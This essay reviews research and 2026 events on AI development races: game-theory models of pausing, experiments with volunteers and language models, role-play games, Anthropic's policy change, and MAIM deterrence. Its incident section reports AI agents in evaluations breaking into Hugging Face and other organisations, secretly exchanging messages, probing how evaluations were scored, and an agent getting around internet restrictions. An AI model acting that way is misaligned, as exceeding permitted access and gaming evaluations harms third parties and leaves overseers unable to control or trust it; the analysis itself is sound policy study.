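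At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. An executive risks nothing by saying this, but it describes a trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why the companies find it hard to stop. In this earlier model, from July 2026, each company advances at full speed until it stops, after which it can never restart.

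The source of the danger also differs. Gan distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having an AI of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable AI whose properties nobody knows yet, and it adds up with each gain in capability. A pause ends step hazard but leaves state hazard in place. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes only state hazard. The main model of *Racing to Ruin* includes only step hazard, so both companies are safe once both have stopped.

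Suppose each company sees immediately when the other stops. If one stops for good, the other has no rival to keep up with, and it will also stop if the hazard exceeds the rate at which further progress would raise its profit. Knowing the other will follow, a company can safely stop first. In every equilibrium, the race therefore ends by the time the hazard reaches that level.

If profits take the same form as before and the hazard rises, both companies stop when the hazard reaches *α*. Both would have been better off stopping earlier, at *α* − *β*, because part of what each company gains from going further comes at the other's expense. Neither can bring about that earlier stop by threatening to restart. Fudenberg and Koh point out that reversible stops would allow such threats, but could also allow a race to continue past the point where it would otherwise have ended.

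Slow monitoring can make an endless race possible again. In one example, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.25, the hazard is a constant 1, and the companies discount the future at only 0.1. Stopping together immediately is worth 10 times a company's current profit, while racing until the disaster is worth about 1.2 times. But a company that stops first risks its rival not noticing in time. If noticing takes more than 15 units of time on average, an endless race becomes an equilibrium, although stopping together is also one.

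A delay of fifteen units is long when the average wait for the disaster is one unit. The rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of noticing before the disaster that the other company has stopped, but a company still loses nothing on average by stopping first. The companies can tolerate such a long delay in this example because they have so much to gain from stopping together. When the rival would notice sooner, each company still prefers to stop second, so they go somewhat too far. As the delay gets shorter, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

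Faster news can make matters worse if the companies don't trust each other. Suppose each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop under any circumstances. In the same example:

- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, two rational companies can stop together at the outset.
- If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each company would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Neither provides the proof, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.
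- If it takes less than about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow quickly.

Slightly better monitoring is therefore not always an improvement. No such exception appears in the first model, because both companies in it are certain that their opponent is rational.

The distinction between state and step hazard also affects whether warnings about danger slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that if stopping left a permanent state hazard, a higher level of danger would prolong the race. Companies that already expect a disaster have less future profit to protect, so they risk less by going on. Evidence that further progress would increase the danger would hold them back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, a higher state hazard favours pacing, because safety can catch up and end the hazard.

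### What the common danger fails to prevent in Gan's model

Neither of these models estimates how many months a race would save or how likely it is to end in catastrophe. Gan gives numbers for both, but in a single-author working paper. Its main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which offered them only "for the sake of example". Gan's results therefore illustrate how the causes of a race interact and don't estimate the danger from any real laboratory.

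Each of his three laboratories chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The table compares their race with what would happen over the same period of development if the laboratories stopped pursuing the prize for speed, took account of the harm they now ignore, or did both. In every row, laboratories use 5% of their computing power for safety.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
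|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the harm its own research may do | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| One rule sets the best common pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The probability under a common rule falls further, to about 4%, if the laboratories also raise their safety share to 25%.

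The share of the danger attributed to the prize depends on which cause we remove first. Removing the prize for speed first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. But if each laboratory first counts all the harm from its own research, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the harm needs only a third as much benefit to justify going faster, and the prize is by far the largest benefit.

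If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the prize closes 69% of the gap when it is the first change made and 20% when it is the second.

A laboratory can do little by slowing down alone. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power used for research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. For the same reason, Gan expects little from voluntary measures such as the White House Accord of September 2026, which leaves each laboratory free to choose its speed.

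Gan's result shows that unconditional restraint achieves little, but it doesn't rule out restraint that each laboratory makes conditional on the others'. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies may pace without an agreement because each can pace on the condition that the others do, and speed up again if one cheats. Gan's laboratories can't respond this way because they choose one level of research for the whole period.

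A common rule in this model is also close to a complete halt, with the laboratories putting less than a thousandth of their computing power into capability research for almost six years. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, it could at best lower the probability from 75% to 47%. That is still a large improvement, and the 47% figure may be a better guide to what a politically possible rule could achieve.

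Gan also finds that the laboratories would slow to the best common pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. Each laboratory's research would then advance all three systems, so none could get ahead by moving faster. This would require much more disclosure than letting an evaluator see how capable a system is. In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal, since laboratories would keep some findings back and foreign competitors would read the rest.

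The results depend heavily on how strongly the market rewards a head start, which nobody has measured for AI. If that reward were half as strong as Gan assumed, the laboratories would spend 8% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If the period at full speed lasted less than about 13 months, no level of competition would reproduce the assumed race.

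### From companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh write about companies, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The basic reasoning does carry over, because a state that would share in a catastrophe has a selfish reason to hold back and can make its restraint conditional on its rival's. Restraint should be easier for states in one respect, because a government should care about the deaths of its citizens, while the companies in these models lose only their profits in a disaster.

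But secrecy does more damage between states, because they have more to gain from a lead. Suppose rivalry raises both the value of one's own progress and the harm from the other side's progress by the same amount, so that *α* goes from 2 to 3 and *β* from 1 to 2 in the earlier example. Joint pacing is still better than joint racing once the hazard reaches 0.5, since *α* − *β* is unchanged. However, the hazard at which a leader would slow down regardless of what its rival did rises from 1 to 1.5. At a hazard of 0.9, the longest delay in detecting cheating that pacing can survive falls from about 0.61 to 0.19. The two states would have as much reason to want joint restraint as the two companies had, but would need to detect cheating about three times as fast. Governments can also hide a military programme more easily than a company can hide a product it intends to sell.

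A decisive advantage would also remove the threat of retaliation that sustains pacing. These models can't represent this, because in them a side that cheats gains only a limited lead and the other side can still punish it by racing.

However, the leader may lose less of its lead by slowing down than these models assume. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a company that has fallen behind can catch up at full speed by its own efforts. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American AI models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If that is right, the United States could slow down for a while and lose less of its lead than a company whose rival doesn't depend on its work. How much less depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American work.

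Both sides in these models also agree on how dangerous the technology is. Companies that hire from the same pool of researchers might nearly agree, but two rival governments could easily differ, and each might suspect that the other's warnings are a trick to slow it down. Each side's restraint depends on how dangerous it believes the technology is. In the example with two companies, one that put the hazard at 0.3 would race even if its rival was right to put it at 0.9.

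## Evidence that competitors cut corners, and evidence that they hold back

In theory, rivals may cut corners or hold back, depending on the stakes and on what they can see of each other. Evidence of what people actually do comes from an experiment with volunteers, role-play exercises and the record of the AI companies.

### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned the race into a game with a cash prize. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each player took the role of a technology company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also earned 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player chose. Games lasted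 at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

The player whose company was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe development half the time faced a 30% risk. Players who tied split the prize and faced the same kind of risk. Losers faced none and kept the few points they had earned along the way. The risk was therefore private, as in the model by Han and colleagues from which the game derives. One player's recklessness could deprive the other of the prize but could not cause a disaster for both.

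Let *r* be the maximum risk. A player who makes the same choice in every round earns these points on average:

| Player's own choice | Opponent always safe | Opponent always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − *r*) | 68 × (1 − *r*) |

Against a safe opponent, unsafe play pays better if 121.6 × (1 − *r*) is more than 59, which is true when *r* is below 0.515. Against an unsafe opponent, it pays better when *r* is below 0.921. This gives three ranges:

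- If *r* is below 0.515, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Above 0.132 this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would earn more if both were safe.
- If *r* is between 0.515 and 0.921, joint safety and joint recklessness are both equilibria, as in a trust dilemma.
- If *r* is above 0.921, the only equilibrium is for both players to be safe.

These thresholds apply only to players who always make the same choice. If players can also copy their opponent's last move, constant safe play is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels in the experiment, because a player can choose unsafe development once, stay half a step ahead from then on, and win with hardly any risk.

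In the simple version, players still have a strong reason to behave differently at 60% and 90% risk. By the table's figures, a player at 60% should play safe only if there is at least a 68% chance that the opponent will too. At 90%, a 3% chance is enough. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that the higher risk would produce more safe play, but players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels. Players' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, also did not predict how they played.

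Fernández Domingos and Han later added the group with a maximum of 10%, which chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that account for the pairing and the players' backgrounds. In the 10% group, 69% of players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

The two researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players followed their opponents. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. But in the mixed-effects analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimate is much smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance.

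The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. It rests on an estimate that is barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The estimate also applies only after a round in which both players chose safe development. In the same regression, players who had just chosen unsafe development were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead than if they were behind. The models of races over time differ on whether leaders or laggards take more risks, and this experiment does not settle the question.

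A more basic limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the recklessness the rivalry caused. Some people might have chosen unsafe development even without a competitor, since it paid more in every round. With only £2 at stake, some may not have thought hard about the odds. The risk was also private, so the experiment leaves out the shared hazard on which the accident argument depends.

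### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* replaced the volunteers with language models and kept the private risk the same. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each played 60 times. Over the first five rounds, their rates of unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The two Anthropic models played unsafely 22% and 33% of the time. The human rate was 56%, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54%.

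Groups with similar averages can behave very differently. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas the human players' choices hardly changed between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90%. People also differed from one another far more than runs of the same model did. A statistical analysis found eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the humans, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fit just three.

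The models were also easy to steer. When the prompt described a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' measured taste for risk, by contrast, was almost unrelated to their behavior.

It is also doubtful whether every model could follow the game. The researchers tested a separate, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings only 17% of the time. More capable models may do better, but choosing safe development in this game does not show that a model weighed the danger.

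Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five, and neither model's unsafe rate rose steadily with group size. GPT-5-nano's rate rose from 16% to 27% and then fell to 22%, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. This is only weak evidence against the theoretical result that more competitors usually make a race more dangerous, because increasing the group size also changed the payoffs in each round and made the prompts longer.

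The follow-up therefore does not independently confirm the human results. A language model cannot substitute for a company's managers, and its unsafe rate depends largely on the model and on how the prompt describes its role.

### Role-play exercises

Some simulations give players more than two choices. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies as they develop increasingly advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the memories of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

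They report that the technology companies almost always raced each other when research was public. Companies spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered, but gave it a low priority in their own work. Towards the end of a game, they put most of their resources into capability and hurriedly added the missing safety technologies just before deployment. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

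The players knew about the danger. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. If people who worry about AI accidents cut corners when they play the role of a company, the pressure to do so may come more from the role than from the person.

However, the game's design creates much of that pressure. The facilitators helped design the game so that companies would race unless governments acted early. Teams have victory conditions, and a team that waits on the last turn has no later turn to benefit from waiting. A dice roll usually decides whether the AI is safe, and losing the roll does the player no real harm. These features make gambling at the end of the game more attractive than it would be for a real company.

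The same three people designed the game, judged the effects of the players' actions, recalled what happened and helped to write the paper. They exchanged lessons as they went along, so their recollections are not independent, and written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

Some groups did hold back, pausing development before they reached the most advanced level. The facilitators say that pausing often prevented a catastrophe, though they suspect it is less realistic. In the few games where parties agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, at least one party usually cheated. But the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it wanted to comply, which comes close to inviting it to cheat.

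The exercises show how a race could develop and may reveal moves that a mathematical model leaves out, but they can't show how often real companies would make those moves. They also lacked comparable games without rivals, which was the main weakness of the experiment with volunteers.

### Anthropic's change of policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, the policy's central commitment was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system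 "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

Anthropic gave up that commitment on 24 February 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's incentives lead to a worse result for all. Its reasoning is that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

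Anthropic's policy change is the most direct evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because a leading company gave competition as its reason. Part of its argument matches Gan's result that a laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy because it expected to have to choose between safety and keeping up, so the change doesn't show that it had already made that choice.

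The commitments that remain are conditional. Anthropic promises to follow its own recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. A player in a trust dilemma would make the same promise. Semafor reported in February 2026 (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) that the company would also no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the Armstrong model behaves similarly, taking full precautions only when it is far enough ahead.

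The change matters most for the most capable systems. The company still expects to meet its own recommendations on AI that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, but it says it cannot guarantee safety on its own for AI that could double the pace of AI progress. Loss of control becomes a more serious danger at about that point, so the conditions apply to the systems for which the accident argument makes a firm commitment most important.

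How much the company gave up is disputed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee who pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also acknowledges that the company let people believe it had bound itself more tightly than that. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether it had ever promised to pause alone.

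If the old policy was already conditional, the new version mostly made the condition explicit. Even so, if every laboratory had a clause allowing it to relax its safeguards when another did, a lapse at one would allow all the others to relax theirs. The clause would discourage the first lapse only if each laboratory expected the others to notice it and respond.

Competition may not have been the only reason for the change. The old rules depended on knowing whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and that was becoming harder to determine. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research required more subjective judgments than it would like. Even a company without rivals might want to loosen a rule it could no longer apply with confidence.

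In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This is weaker than a promise to pause, but a company's actions under pressure may be better evidence of whether it will hold back than either kind of statement.

### Pauses and delays in the summer of 2026

OpenAI held back several times within two months. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, September 2026, *Path to Astra*). It began to release GPT-6 Astra within a week of restarting that run.

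In late September OpenAI went further and paused other tool-based training, testing and operation of its most capable models. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, quotes the company as saying that it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. A few days later, Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its own tests showed that the model did not reliably keep to the tasks it had permission to do.

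Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

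OpenAI shelved its model although no agreement required it to, and it could not count on its rivals to stop as well. A simple theory of a race to the bottom would not predict this. OpenAI's competitors carried on, with Anthropic launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon eight days later.

But a company can hold back for reasons that have little to do with a shared hazard. An AI model that ignores the limits on its task is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and customers would notice. OpenAI also faced investigations and a loss of trust after its agents attacked another company. These problems hurt the developer, so even a company that cared nothing about harm to others might have paused. The pauses therefore show that developers will give up speed when recklessness would hurt them. They are weaker evidence that developers would slow down to avoid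 a catastrophic accident when there has been no visible warning and most of the expected harm would fall on other people.

The pauses whose length is known were also short. A two-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than even the 12-month slowdown that Gan considered. Nobody outside the companies knows whether a rival's progress shortened the pauses.

Zuckerberg's example needs particular caution because he mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, which gave him a reason to present companies as able to restrain themselves. Companies also have good reason to announce delays made for safety and to keep quiet about skipped tests, so the public record probably contains a larger share of the restraint than of the corner-cutting.

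### What the incidents say about haste

Most of these pauses followed incidents in which AI agents attacked real organisations during tests. In the best-documented incident, between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

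On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that its staff or contractors had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The earliest of these evaluations was in April.

The incidents happened during evaluations, which developers run partly to find out how dangerous their systems are, so they are not proof that the companies were hurrying. A company that cared only about speed could have skipped the evaluations. If either company cut a corner, it was in how it secured and supervised the tests.

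METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying more to understand how the evaluation was scored than to steal the answers. This resembles the unintended reward-seeking that reinforcement learning often produces, which could happen even at a laboratory with no competitors and plenty of time. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that advanced AI can fail unexpectedly than that rivalry makes developers careless.

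OpenAI's delay in tracing the attack to its own agents is more relevant to haste. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A developer that lets over a thousand agents practise hacking should be able to tell within hours what they have attacked. The delay suggests that OpenAI had expanded its testing faster than its ability to supervise it. Competition may explain that, but so may overconfidence in the barriers around the test.

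Anthropic's incidents look more like ordinary error, at least from the company's description. People misconfigure computer systems in every industry, including those without a race. However, the breaches went back to April and the company didn't disclose them until the end of July, and a single slip is less likely to explain several breaches than one. People also make more mistakes when they are short of time, so a configuration error could still result from haste.

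OpenAI's later trouble is somewhat more suggestive of corner-cutting. On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, an agent in training again got around the company's restrictions, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI had already had a serious warning and paused to respond to it. Either it resumed training before its safeguards were ready, or it wrongly believed they were ready. Resuming too early would be corner-cutting if commercial pressure set the date. Misjudging the safeguards would be a mistake about a difficult technical problem, and more time might not have revealed it.

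### How to tell competition from carelessness

Whether lapses come from competition or carelessness matters because the remedies differ. If competition causes them, an agreement to slow down could help, but better staff training will do little as long as speed is rewarded. A careless laboratory could keep making the same mistakes at half the speed, so it would need better procedures, inspections and liability for damage.

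The two causes should leave different traces:

| Evidence | If competition is the cause | If carelessness is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Time for safety tests before a release | It shrinks when a rival is about to release a model | It does not depend on what rivals are doing |
| Records of a skipped or shortened check | Managers knew about the check and chose the earlier date | Nobody thought of the check, or everyone assumed that someone else had done it |
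| Safety at developers with a large lead | It is better than at developers in a close contest | It is about the same |
| Length of a pause | It ends when a competitor catches up | It ends when staff believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have fixed the problem |

Internal records would be the most direct evidence that competition leads developers to cut corners. The clearest example would be a written record of management refusing a safety team's request for more time because of a competitor's launch. One such case would show that this can happen, but a comparison of many releases could show how often it does. The comparison would have to include releases that went well, because a study of accidents alone would miss the rushed releases that caused no harm.

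Some of this information may become available, because Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Besides measuring what the models can do, these evaluators could record when each test was due, who shortened it and why. OpenAI's latest pause could also provide evidence. If it ended soon after a rival's release, without any new safeguards that outsiders could check, that would support the competitive explanation.

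Competition can make a company more careless even if nobody decides to accept more risk. A company that doubles its staff and runs ten times as many tests to keep up will have more inexperienced people and less supervision. Its records might then contain only honest mistakes, even though none would have happened at a slower pace. Investigators who looked only at individual decisions would miss this indirect effect, but they would find it by comparing the same company in calmer and more competitive periods.

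Experiments could separate the causes better than the industry record can. Researchers could have some volunteers develop a technology alone and others develop the same one against a rival, with the same rewards for each step. They could give a random half of the players a head start, so that a player's position no longer depended on earlier recklessness. They could also make a setback for either player wipe out both players' earnings. Neither existing experiment can test whether people become more careful when an accident would also hurt their rival, or less careful because the rival's recklessness could ruin them anyway, but this change would.

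## The decisive-advantage case, for racing and for restraint

A government that trusted its own laboratories to be careful could still want either to race or to agree on restraint, because it feared what a rival would do with a superintelligence that worked as intended.

### What a decisive advantage would require

The first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the others only if its AI improved too fast for rivals to match and gave the state a way to defeat nuclear retaliation. The lead would also have to last long enough for the state to use it.

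*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the most plausible source of such a leap is an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that AI systems carry out without people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has raised the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year. Suppose a country with a seven-month lead starts a recursion that makes progress ten times as fast. By the time its rival starts its own recursion seven months later, the leader has made as much progress as would now take 70 months. Its lead is still seven months, but the gap in capability is ten times as large.

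Nobody knows how large a gap would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI may improve in many small steps, none of which gives its owner dominance over a rival one step behind. A state whose AI was at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, reaching superintelligence a week early would give a state very little advantage.

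A rival's nuclear weapons are harder to overcome than its slower economy or weaker army. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks so that a cyberattack can't reach them. He also doubts that swarms of tiny drones, using small explosions to block missile launchers, would stop every missile. Disabling 95% of 600 warheads would leave 30. The leading state might be able to win such a war and still decide that victory would not justify losing several cities, but its rival could not count on that.

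The leader also needs time to turn better AI into military power. It has to design new weapons, build them in large numbers and deploy them before rivals steal the AI or attack the project. It also has to keep control of its own systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that recursive self-improvement fast enough to create a huge lead would also make loss of control more likely, and that no government would have the advantage if control were lost.

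### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024, in a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", that China is still in contention, and that the survival of the free world is at stake. On this view, AI able to do most work would greatly speed up economic growth and technological progress, which would produce military superiority. An authoritarian state that won the race could use the same technology to control its population and make its dominance permanent. A democracy that held back alone would not remove this danger and might make it worse.

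Dario Amodei of Anthropic also argued in 2024 that a more democratic world depends on democracies building such AI before authoritarian states do. Hendrycks and Khoja quote him as saying that because AI systems can help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". By September 2026 he was asking the industry to coordinate on its pace, which is compatible with wanting democracies to stay ahead.

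Advocates of racing also answer the charge of recklessness. Safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, in which case slowing AI down would slow their work too. And in the Armstrong model, a leader that is far ahead can take full precautions and still stay ahead, so a large American lead might be safer than a close contest.

If one state is bound to gain a decisive advantage, this is a strong argument that it should be a democracy. It is a much weaker guide to what the other states would do in the meantime. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario, based on Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's ideas, in which the American government races to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. It would have to stay ahead, keep its AI under control and away from terrorists, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, prevent a power grab at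 home, and avoid war with the countries it was about to dominate.

### How the same fear supports restraint

If losing the race means being dominated, those who are behind have a strong reason to act before it ends. Promises from the leader would do little to reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that it would use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Delaney argues that such a promise is hard to make credible because, once the United States had a decisive advantage, the usual international pressures could no longer make it keep its word. He suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that it would accept such a strict constraint.

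A simple calculation shows what a threatened state would weigh. Let *q* be its estimate of the probability that it will be dominated if it does nothing, *s* the probability that sabotage would prevent this, and *w* the probability that sabotage would lead to war. If it considers war twice as bad as domination, sabotage is worthwhile when

*q* × *s* > 2*w*.

At *q* = 50% and *s* = 80%, the state should accept any risk of war below 20%. If *q* is 10%, that threshold falls to 4%. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction would leave its rival alone, but one convinced of the danger might take very large risks.

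A bid for monopoly could therefore end in war even if the leader had no plan to attack anyone. Katzke and Futerman give this as one reason not to race. States that can't compete in AI may be the most dangerous, because they can't protect themselves by catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country such as Russia might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

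### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger as a source of stability. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter one another from seeking an AI monopoly by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to achieving one.

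The trigger is an AI project that could upset the balance of power. Hendrycks's main example is a recursion in which thousands of AI systems do fully automated AI research. The response escalates in steps:

1. Spies or hackers covertly interfere with the training of the AI.
2. The threatened state openly attacks the project with cyberweapons.
3. It destroys data centres or their power supplies.
4. It widens the conflict to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

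The gradual steps give the other side a chance to back down. If the threat works, no state openly tries to build superintelligence, and each has enough leverage to demand inspections of the others' projects. Hendrycks and Khoja want this to last for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply, but MAIM relies on striking before the dangerous event. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore think it unfair to judge MAIM by whether a state could identify its attacker and retaliate, since the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who would carry it out.

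*Superintelligence Strategy* both predicts that states will behave like this and recommends that they make the arrangement more stable. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming that the ones before it are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
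| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | 60% |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down. That would not necessarily lead to a world war, but it is the kind of confrontation that makes a bid for monopoly dangerous. These are one researcher's judgments, and he expects reasonable people to disagree about much of the underlying argument.

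### What critics object to, and how the proposal's defenders reply

A state can sabotage a project in time only if it knows how far the project has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that security at most laboratories is so lax that spies can find out the rest. They also expect a state to have months or years to act before a rival's sudden advance becomes unanswerable. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks.

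Their reply is reasonable for current AI projects, but it depends on those projects staying easy to spy on. As Barnett and Scher observe, security would have to be strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists but weak enough to let rival states look inside. A company that improved its security for good reasons could leave a foreign government unsure what it was doing, and that government may then attack too early.

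Even a well-informed government would have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI development has no single event, like a missile launch, that would clearly call for a response. If AI systems did 30% of a laboratory's research one year, 60% the next and 90% the year after, it would be hard to say which increase justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. They have not defined how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

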